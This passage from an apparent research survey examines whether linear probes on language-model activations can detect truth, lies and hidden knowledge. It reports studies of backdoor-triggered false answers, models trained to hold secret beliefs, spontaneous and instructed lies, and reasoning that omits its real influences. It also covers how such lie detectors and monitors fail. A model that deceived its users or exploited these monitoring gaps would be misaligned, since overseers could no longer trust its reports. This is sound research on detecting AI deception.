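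Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, using the right answers as labels, and then applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe can learn two things from Alice's prompts that fit the labels equally well: which answer is correct, or which answer the model is about to give. With Bob, the two come apart. To measure the outcome, they took a probe of Bob's answers as the floor and a probe of the truth in Alice's prompts as the ceiling, and computed

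gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one with each possible answer appended to the prompt. It recovered 89 percent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered 75 percent of the gap on the researchers' unrounded figures.

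Probes from middle layers were more reliable than those from late layers, which sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The last layer still contained the truth, though. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe there on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Late layers prepare the output, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts can do well by reading the coming answer, but this fails when the answer is false. A probe is less likely to rely on the coming answer in a middle layer, which contains less information about it.

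A researcher who does not know when a model errs cannot check for this directly. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin, which requires only trusted examples. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.88. CCS rarely switched to Bob's answer in any layer, but it was less accurate, recovering 54 percent of the gap in the harder test. It was also sensitive to how questions were worded. On one base model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording cut the share recovered from 67 percent to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell from 87 to 83 percent.

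### Whether the original knowledge survives training

These experiments assume that a model trained to give Bob's answers still has its old knowledge when it does so. The high AUROC on Bob's prompts supports this for quirky models, but their training makes it more likely. Half of the training task is to answer Alice's prompts correctly, which requires the model to keep the knowledge and switch between two uses of it. Fine-tuning that rewarded only false answers would not require the model to keep the true ones.

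How a model is fine-tuned may matter too. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. When they updated all the weights instead, their best method recovered 69 percent of the gap in the harder test, down from 76 percent.

Cooney and colleagues looked for behaviour that depends on a model's supposed belief, without asking about the belief itself. Other groups had trained models to secretly believe that the user is a man or a woman. Translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing a gender, so a model that holds the belief should reveal it. One of those models, trained to believe the user is a woman, still assumed a man in 23 percent of such tests. Cooney and colleagues' own versions assumed the gender they had been taught in 60 percent of cases for one base model and 78 percent for another. Even a model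 that fully held the belief would not score 100 percent, because some of the questions can be answered without assuming a gender.

Some models trained to give false answers may no longer store the correct ones. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) examined models that another group had trained to answer reading questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained a trigger, such as a woman's first name. They asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct. When models gave false answers on instruction, the average estimate was between 0.05 and 0.12. When the trigger caused the false answers, it was between 0.45 and 0.87 in the six combinations of model and trigger that worked as intended. Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger rated its false answers at 0.87 and its correct ones at 0.89, and the probabilities of the tokens it wrote did not distinguish them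 either.

These statements by the model cannot show what its residual stream contains, since the training may have taught it to endorse its false answers as well as give them. But if a truth probe failed on this model, it would be unclear whether the probe was at fault or the model no longer represented the correct answer when the trigger was present.

### Context and the truth direction

Even when the knowledge survives, the direction that encodes it may change with context. A sycophantic answer follows a user's remark, and a lie often follows an instruction, so a probe trained on bare statements has to work alongside text that was not in its training data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how added text affects truth vectors in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

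The researchers told the model either to support or to refute each statement, so that one completion was true and the other false. They did this with and without a relevant passage. In each case, they took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and subtracted its value for the false completion from its value for the true one to get a truth vector. They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage and compared their lengths.

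In the early layers the two vectors were nearly at right angles, as unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions usually are. The angle was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the vectors never pointed in exactly the same direction. After that the angle mostly stayed level, but in three of the models it grew again when the passage contradicted what the model had learnt in training. The passage also tended to lengthen the vector. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector was 1.34 times as long with passages that agreed with the model's knowledge and 1.20 times as long with passages that contradicted it, though results for the other models were mixed.

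The middle layers thus look like the best place for a probe that must work across contexts, which agrees with the results from the quirky models. But the angle is weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because calling a true statement false would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues measured how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, which may have as much to do with the instruction as with the facts. They also kept only statements on which the model followed all four instructions, so cases where the passage changed the model's judgment of the statement may be missing.

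### Recognising deception and producing it

A model that can judge a text to be deceptive does not necessarily represent that judgement while writing the text. Asad and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They showed each model a response it had written earlier, asked whether the response was deceptive, and trained a probe on the residual stream just before the model gave its verdict. Another model, which had read both the response and the reasoning behind it, provided the labels. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 when the model being probed saw only the final answer.

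Asad and colleagues then applied the same directions to activations recorded while the model was writing. They took pairs of responses to the same question, one deceptive and one not, and averaged the activations over each response. The deceptive response scored higher in 66 to 69 percent of pairs. They also tried 100 random directions, and the top five percent of these separated the pairs at least 73 percent of the time in Qwen and 82 percent in GPT-OSS. By that standard, the recognition direction was no more active during deception than a random direction.

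The comparison has little power, however, because a few components dominate the averaged activations. The largest of them tracks response length, so almost any direction will separate long responses from short ones. The probes did somewhat better on the part of the text that contains Qwen's answer, at 75 to 78 percent, but still did not clearly beat chance. Asad and colleagues conclude only that they cannot claim the model represents its deception while producing it. A monitoring probe that works when the model reviews its answer may not work on the answer itself.

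### Forecasts that leave out their reasons

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of omission. They mainly studied an 8-billion-parameter model that reads news articles, reasons in writing, and then states the probability that an event will happen. They deleted one article at a time and compared the new forecast with the old.

In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, or 23 percent, the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs on the same prompt. The article had influenced the forecast, but a reader of the reasoning would not have noticed its removal. Sarfati and colleagues had also trained a probe to predict from the residual stream at layer 20 whether a forecast would prove correct. In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved by 0.065 on average, and in the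 same direction as the forecast 78.5 percent of the time. In cases where the forecast changed equally but the reasoning changed visibly, the estimate moved by 0.088.

The residual stream therefore contained information about an influence that the explanation left out. This is a weaker result than finding a truth that the model withholds, because the forecast had also moved, and comparing the two stated probabilities would show the change. The probe also does not identify the article responsible. Over the whole test set, a different probe at layer 21 distinguished correct forecasts from incorrect ones no better than the model's stated probability did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758), although its estimates matched the actual success rates more closely.

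Probes that read the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, already reached about 0.76. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer immediately, without reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on 67 percent of questions. Much of what a probe finds during the reasoning may therefore have been present before the reasoning began.

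### Larger models and lies nobody asked for

The models in most of these experiments have fewer than 100 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them probes on the residual stream, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under prompts that led them to lie through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. The researchers kept only the questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detection of 0.41 to 0.71. On GLM 5.1, a large recent model, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91.

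Both probes were much less accurate on models that had learnt to lie through fine-tuning. The first averages its readings over the tokens of the response, and its median balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to chance. The second reads the residual stream where the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie?", which requires the model to review what it said. This probe still reached 0.65. Part of the drop came from the thresholds. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they usually ranked lies above honest answers, but the cut-off that the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer fell between them.

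To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the secret's subject, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training it into the model. The first probe was still near chance, so fine-tuning can't be the only reason it failed. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained versions.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed or specially trained to lie are closer to what a monitor would have to catch, and they seem to be much harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but these figures mix lies that the prompt asked for with spontaneous ones. The probe detected the requested lies almost perfectly, while at its working threshold it flagged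 only 9 percent of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2 percent in the larger. Training the probe on the model's own responses did not fix this. The researchers do not regard the low detection rates as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Misleading emphasis may leave less of a trace than a plainly false answer, such as the wrong capital city. The probe may also have learnt to detect the instruction to lie, which could be true of nearly every probe in this area.

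Other groups have tried to rule out that possibility by design. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) studies models that say they do not know an answer, which is a lie only if they do know it. Its "knowledge direction" comes from questions that the model can and cannot answer, without any examples of lying. But the two sets of questions differ enough in topic and form that a classifier given only their text can tell them apart 95 percent of the time. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests another weakness by running eight earlier linear probes on models that play characters with false beliefs, where a false statement may be sincere within the role.

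### Which layer, which token, and to what effect

Several of these results come from middle layers, though the best depth depends on the task. Marks and Tegmark read the truth of short statements at layer 15 of 40, and the forecasting probes did best in layers 19 to 24 of 36. Asad and colleagues' probes for recognised deception worked best three-quarters of the way through the model. Choosing a single layer may be unnecessary, since *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and unspoken deception, uses probes at six depths, from 30 to 90 percent of the way through.

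Token position matters at least as much. The quirky models are the most direct evidence for the residual-stream hypothesis. Three of the seven probing methods read the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives Bob's wrong answer, and the better two of these recovered 68 and 69 percent of the gap in the harder test. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the useful vector was at the end of the statement, several tokens before the verdict. It still affected the verdict, so attention must have carried its effect forward through the keys and values computed there. This finding therefore supports both the residual stream as the location at the end of the statement and the cache as the location for later tokens.

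Finding the truth in the residual stream with a probe does not show how the model uses it while giving a false answer. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts by moving its residual stream along a truth direction, but that model's task was to answer correctly. Adarsh and colleagues also flipped outputs by steering along their vectors, but this may have reversed the instruction to support or refute. Mallen and colleagues found that difference-in-means directions influenced the output of quirky models far more than logistic regression directions did, even where both recovered similar shares of the gap. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other, likewise found that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together. A model could carry the correct answer to its last layer, where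 a probe finds it, while the components that choose Bob's answer use other information.

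## Whether a probe finds the model's own knowledge or something easier to detect

"The probe predicts truth, so the model knows the truth" sounds like a single step, but it needs several premises:

1. Only truth fits the probe's training signal. No other property of the text, or of the model's coming answer, fits it equally well.
2. The model has learnt something about the statements that people labelled true or false, and the probe reads the right token.
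3. The probe's output changes only when something relevant to the statement's truth changes.
4. The output carries more than the model's confidence in its next word.
5. It also carries more than the difficulty of the question, which an outsider could estimate without access to the model.

Any of these can fail while the probe's accuracy stays high.

### Arbitrary features and contrast-consistent search

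Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives "yes" and "no" probabilities adding up to 1. It uses no labels, so it depends heavily on the premise that few features other than truth meet this condition. Burns and colleagues expected the premise to hold, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every two-valued feature of a question can meet the condition.

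The proof is short. Take any such feature h, for example h = 1 if the question begins with "What" and h = 0 if it doesn't. Let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" version. Then

consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss is as low as possible, and the probe classifies every question according to h. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss and produces that classification. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe found truth. But the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express these alternatives, or that training would find them.

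Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, two versions of each film review, one ending with a positive verdict and the other with a negative one. They added the word "Banana" to both versions of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead perfectly separated the reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked out the added word.

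This result is puzzling because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both versions of a review the same output, and its consistency loss would be 1. One explanation, from the discussion under a forum post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, is that the probe responds to the combination of label and word. Its output is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two pairings. A linear probe can do this only if the model already has a direction for the combination, which it apparently does.

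The word "Banana" is unlikely to be left in a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. For a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when they repeated the opinion several times. They concede that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs at all, since detecting whether the final word matched the one in Alice's sentence would have been enough. In a subtler test, the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer on those texts, though the two standard methods mostly gave the right topic. When the researchers tried to recover the mistaken beliefs associated with political positions, they found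 only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. There is thus stronger evidence that these methods detect prominent features of the text than that they detect the beliefs of simulated people.

The attempt to identify truth from consistency alone failed, but this doesn't show that the truth was missing from the activations. In the "Banana" experiment, the activations also grouped, less prominently, by the reviews' actual sentiment, and logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all the experiments. Farquhar and colleagues would reconsider if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters it simulates.

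### Labels that fit two properties at once

A probe trained on correct labels won't learn to detect "Banana", but it may still detect a property that coincides with truth in every training example, as the model's upcoming answer did on the quirky models' Alice prompts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

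On ally trials, "the true bit" and "the answer that the game prescribes" are the same list of labels, so a probe trained on these trials could be detecting either. On rival trials the two are opposites. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by truth, it ranks incorrectly by prescribed answer, so

AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial. In the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, because it almost perfectly tracked the prescribed answer instead. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learnt to hide or erase the true bit. In earlier layers, the first probe also detected the true bit without error. Similarly, probes on the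 quirky models tended to switch to Bob's answer only in late layers.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, and Jayabahu did not test the probes with equal numbers. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of the input instead of something the model worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe for this inferred bit stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. However, three attempts to train a model to lie to rivals about an inferred bit failed, so the clearest result is still for a stated bit.

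Testing a probe on more examples like its training data does not show whether it detects the model's own knowledge or something easier. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. These probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and reused unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A researcher with only the retrained probe might have reported that this prompt reversed the model's representation of truth.

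Researchers train probes on very different datasets. Of the eight earlier probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares, one used 129,776 responses, and another used a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The eight differ mainly in which unwanted properties their training data can separate from the one the probe is meant to detect.

### Statements that the model cannot judge

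A database can show that the statement "Bissau is in Congo" is false even if the model has never learnt anything about Bissau. If a probe labels the statement false in that case, it may be relying on a pattern in the dataset. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that truth probes usually rest on three mistaken assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, that human labels reflect what the model has learnt, and that the signal is at the last token.

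They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learnt to be true or false. They tested probes on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. To test two-way probes such as Marks and Tegmark's difference in means fairly, they added conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of plausible labels. A statement counted as neither unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The two-way probes still often confidently labelled invented statements true or false, and they transferred poorly between subjects.

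Probe performance also depended on which tokens were tested. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false, but probes trained on the last token confidently labelled even words like "the" and "of". Their performance fell sharply when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied them to every token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method treats a sentence as a bag of tokens, learns which few carry the signal, and trains separate detectors for true, false and neither. It did about as well on whole sentences as on last tokens and transferred better than the alternatives.

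Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, and conclude that models encode truth and falsehood along separate dimensions. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that two-way probes fail. Each detector had to reject statements containing invented names, such as "Staakess", as well as the statements the other detector was meant to find. Invented names may just look strange to the model, and any component that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones would enter both directions with the same sign and make them less opposed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that invented names need further validation as a substitute for facts a model doesn't know. They also still train the true and false detectors on human labels, although the third category allows for statements the model knows nothing about.

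### Text that should make no difference

If a probe measures how strongly the model takes a statement to be true, evidence should change its output and gibberish should not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by placing a premise before a hypothesis. The premise might be that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. They measured how far the real premise moved the probe's output, and then how far it moved after they replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence. Dividing the second movement by the first gives an error score:

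error = |output with irrelevant text − output with no premise| / |output with real premise − output with no premise|

If the real premise raises the probe's output from 0.5 to 0.7 and random characters lower it to 0.4, the error is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. For probes trained only on hypotheses without premises, the average error was often close to 1, so irrelevant text moved the output about as far as relevant evidence did. On Llama 2 7B, training with premises reduced the error on science questions to between roughly 0.4 and 0.7. Even these probes respond to much more than evidence, though some of the error may come from cases where the real premise had little effect, which makes the denominator small.

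But Schouten and colleagues also found evidence that the probe's direction may play some part in the model's inference. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations of a premise along this direction, from "true" towards "false", and then read the hypothesis with the same probe. The probe's probability fell for hypotheses that followed from the premise, by at most about ten percentage points, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted it. If the direction were only a by-product of processing the text, moving the premise along it should not change the reading of a later sentence in the expected way. The effect was modest, though, and they measured it with the probe, not in the model's answers.

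A change of speaker can also change a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model plays both sides of an argument about whether language models are conscious, and its representation of which claims are factual flips with the role. The researchers attribute this to role-play, not to a change in what the model knows. If they are right, a truth probe may read what is true according to the current speaker. In the helium question, the user has just asserted that the answer is (B), so a probe that switched to hydrogen could mean either that the model had lost the correct answer or that the probe was now reading the user's point of view.

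Rewording a statement without changing its meaning is another change that shouldn't affect whether it registers as true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewords true and false statements in this way, making them look less and less like the model's training text, and measures how well the two can still be told apart. It concludes that the separation depends on superficial resemblance to the training text. One of its three measures uses the model's output probabilities, so the comparison isn't limited to probes on activations.

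### Output confidence

A probe may also recover something that the output already shows. When a model gives a next token a probability of 99 percent, it is usually right, so a probe that detects high confidence will seem to detect correctness. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses partial correlation to measure how much of a probe's signal confidence accounts for.

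A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after subtracting what a third predicts about each of them. With one control variable z, it is

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose that a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's error, and that both have a correlation of 0.6 with the model's lack of confidence. The partial correlation between score and error, controlling for lack of confidence, is then (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, which is less than half of the original correlation. Carmichael computes a partial correlation using ranks instead of raw values and controls for two variables, the probability of the most likely token and the length of the activation vector.

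In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.514 before these controls and 0.289 after them. Across 14 models, the controls removed between 43.8 and 75.8 percent of the signal, with an average of 60.3 percent. A stricter test on GPT-2 also subtracted whatever a small neural network could predict from the last layer, which left a correlation of 0.099. So the middle layers contained a little information that those output-side predictors did not recover.

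In some models, almost nothing was left even with the milder controls. The remainder was 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.313 in Mistral 7B, which has the same width and the same number of layers and heads. The two models were trained differently, so Carmichael looked at the Pythia models, which were trained on nearly the same data by nearly the same recipe. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads ended at about 0.10, while six other configurations ended between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three reached 0.314 early in training, then lost most of it while getting better at predicting text. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

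However, Carmichael's probes predict per-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model can predict a true continuation and still have a high loss because the article used another word. The loss is also computed from the same output distribution as the confidence, so a large overlap between them is expected. The 60.3 percent is therefore a reason to control for confidence when using probes, but it doesn't estimate how much of a truth probe's signal is confidence. Truth and lie probes have also worked well on Llama 3.1 8B, where the remainder nearly vanished.

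The model's confidence in the answer it is about to give also cannot explain the results of the best probes on the quirky models, because those probes favoured the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one.

### Question difficulty

Many probes are trained to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. They can succeed by recognising hard questions, without detecting what the model knows. Similarly, someone who knows that few people can name the capital of Nauru could predict that a student will get it wrong without knowing anything about that student.

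Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by giving the same questions to different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they trained one probe to predict Llama's success from Llama's own activations at the end of the question, and another to predict it from the activations of Gemma or Qwen. On complete test sets, a model's own activations did not generally predict its success better than those of the best other model.

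But the models agreed so often that this comparison could hardly have detected private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and about 75 percent of mathematics questions. Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations predicted perfectly whether Gemma would be right, and detected nothing else. Its predictions would also be correct for Llama on about 80 percent of factual questions, so information specific to Gemma would look like information about the question itself.

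Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes trained on all questions and tested them only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Training on those questions alone would have taught the probe to predict the opposite of the other model's success. The model's own activations now had an advantage over the other model's on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but not on mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory.

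The advantage is small. The headline figure of about 5 percent is the share of the remaining room for improvement that a model's own activations close:

gap closed = (own AUROC − other AUROC) / (1 − other AUROC)

In a follow-up analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the statistically significant gains on factual questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on trivia questions, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8 percent of the gap to a perfect score, which implies that the other model's activations scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging over layers raised that gain to 0.081. These gains may overstate what a model's own activations add, because on disputed questions any private information the other model has about its own success predicts the first model's failure, which lowers the other probe's score. Models have some private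 information about their factual recall, but on disputed questions it predicts success only slightly better than chance.

As a simpler control, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question's text, such as its words, subject and length. On 784 questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best of these classifiers, which was within the noise. Earlier benchmarks had made probes look better by mixing easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ended. The latter usually name a year, so a classifier can identify them from their text alone.

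In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, activations added 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. A larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only about 6 on the one set tried, so size does not explain the difference. Carmichael's controls left almost no signal in the base version of the same Llama model. The two Llama results are compatible because Kazei predicted whether whole answers were correct and subtracted what was predictable from the question, without accounting for the output probabilities. Some of Llama's 21 to 25 points could therefore reflect output confidence.

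The activations were more informative about whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, adding 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei's explanation is plausible. The model's last layers must encode a refusal because the model is about to produce it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent its answer's correctness at all.

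Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to read the activations of a 2.6-billion-parameter model during its first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated any answer. The probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a further 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. But given one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74 percent of the time, so it had detected more than difficulty. What it detected may not have been hidden, since a language model that read only the written reasoning did about as well.

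However, a second model's activations are a fair control for claims that a probe predicts a model's mistakes, but not for claims that the model represents the facts. If Gemma has also learnt that helium is the right answer, a probe on Gemma will detect this, but that isn't evidence that Llama hasn't learnt it.

### Controls for a convincing result

In the helium case, the most useful control would be to vary the user's opinion independently of the right answer, so that the user is sometimes correct, and to include questions where the model rejects the user's wrong opinion as well as ones where it repeats it. The labels for truth, the user's opinion and the model's answer then differ on some questions, and the experimenter can score the same probe against all three. This requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely, and Jayabahu points out that a monitor may have none for a model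 that nobody has yet caught lying.

Test questions must also be new to the probe. Kirin attributes inflated scores in earlier work on the same model to examples from one question appearing in both the training set and the test set. Holding out whole sentence patterns is a stricter test. Jayabahu's probe for the inferred bit was trained on two patterns and reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two others. For comparisons between prompts or stages of training, Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both an unchanged probe and retrained ones, because either can be misleading. Probes that had learnt to read the stated bit fell to 0.282 on the inferred bit, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

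The baselines should include the text of the question and the model's output probabilities, and should be prepared as carefully as the probe. Kazei notes that comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines slightly favours the probe even when there is no signal, so a lead of a point or two means little. Carmichael ran a random-label control ten times for a Pythia model with a weak signal. The highest score was 0.051, compared with 0.106 with the real labels.

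Invented names provide another check. If a probe confidently places Staakess in Marbate, it is not detecting anything the model has learnt about cities. The probe should also rank the options within a single question. On runs where the model wrote "hydrogen", the probe should still score helium highest, and should do so more often than a classifier given only the question, the options and the user's remark.

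## Whether the output logits already hold what the hidden states hold

A probe on a model's hidden states (its residual stream at some layer and position) is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model's output does not give the same information. The full set of logits in principle preserves nearly everything in the final hidden state, but researchers compare probes with much cruder readouts of the output, and the gap they find depends heavily on which readout they choose.

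### Four ways to read the output

The crudest readout is the answer that the model writes. It shows which answer won, but not by how much. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can instead score any candidate answer by the probability that the model would write it after the question. For a candidate a with tokens a₁ to aₙ, this is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) · P(a₂ | q, a₁) · … · P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

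Cloze scoring multiplies the probabilities a model assigns to each token of an answer. Each probability is below 1, so long answers tend to score low. Taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, corrects for this.

A multiple-choice prompt avoids the problem by giving each candidate answer a letter, so the researcher only has to compare the probabilities of the letters. The model also receives all the options together. Finally, the researcher can give the model a single proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of "correct", usually called P(True).

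The letters and P(True) both require a new prompt, and the logits after that prompt may contain more information than the logits did when the model wrote its wrong answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Inside-Out* where these choices matter. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three output readouts and a linear probe scored six candidate answers.

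| Candidate | Correct? | Cloze score | Cloze score, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
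| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranks the correct candidate higher in all eight, compared with five for P(True) and three for cloze scoring. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked them correctly and there would be no gap. Although the probe ranks every pair correctly, it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct.

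### Hidden knowledge as a difference between rankings

Gekhman and colleagues base their definition of knowledge on this count. For a given question and scoring method,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K resembles an AUROC computed within one question, so distinguishing easy questions from hard ones does not raise it. Internal scoring methods may use any of the model's activations, while external ones may use only its token probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method's average K exceeds that of every external method by a statistically significant margin.

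The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The answers to these questions are hard to guess. For each question, they collected the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, plus 1,000 random samples. Another language model marked the answers. On 64 percent of questions, the model did not produce the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

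The internal method was a linear probe that read the residual stream after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on questions that the model answers correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that they got by sampling more randomly. If they had included many questions that the model cannot answer, the probe might have learnt to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right.

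The probe beat cloze scoring, its length-adjusted version and P(True) for every model and every type of question. Its average K was 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of P(True), which was always the best external method. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without P(True).

For some questions, the model almost never wrote the answer that the probe ranked first. On 9 percent of questions, the reference answer did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples, yet the probe scored it above every wrong candidate. On 7.2 percent of questions, the samples also contained no other wording of the correct answer, and the reference answer's cloze score was below 0.01.

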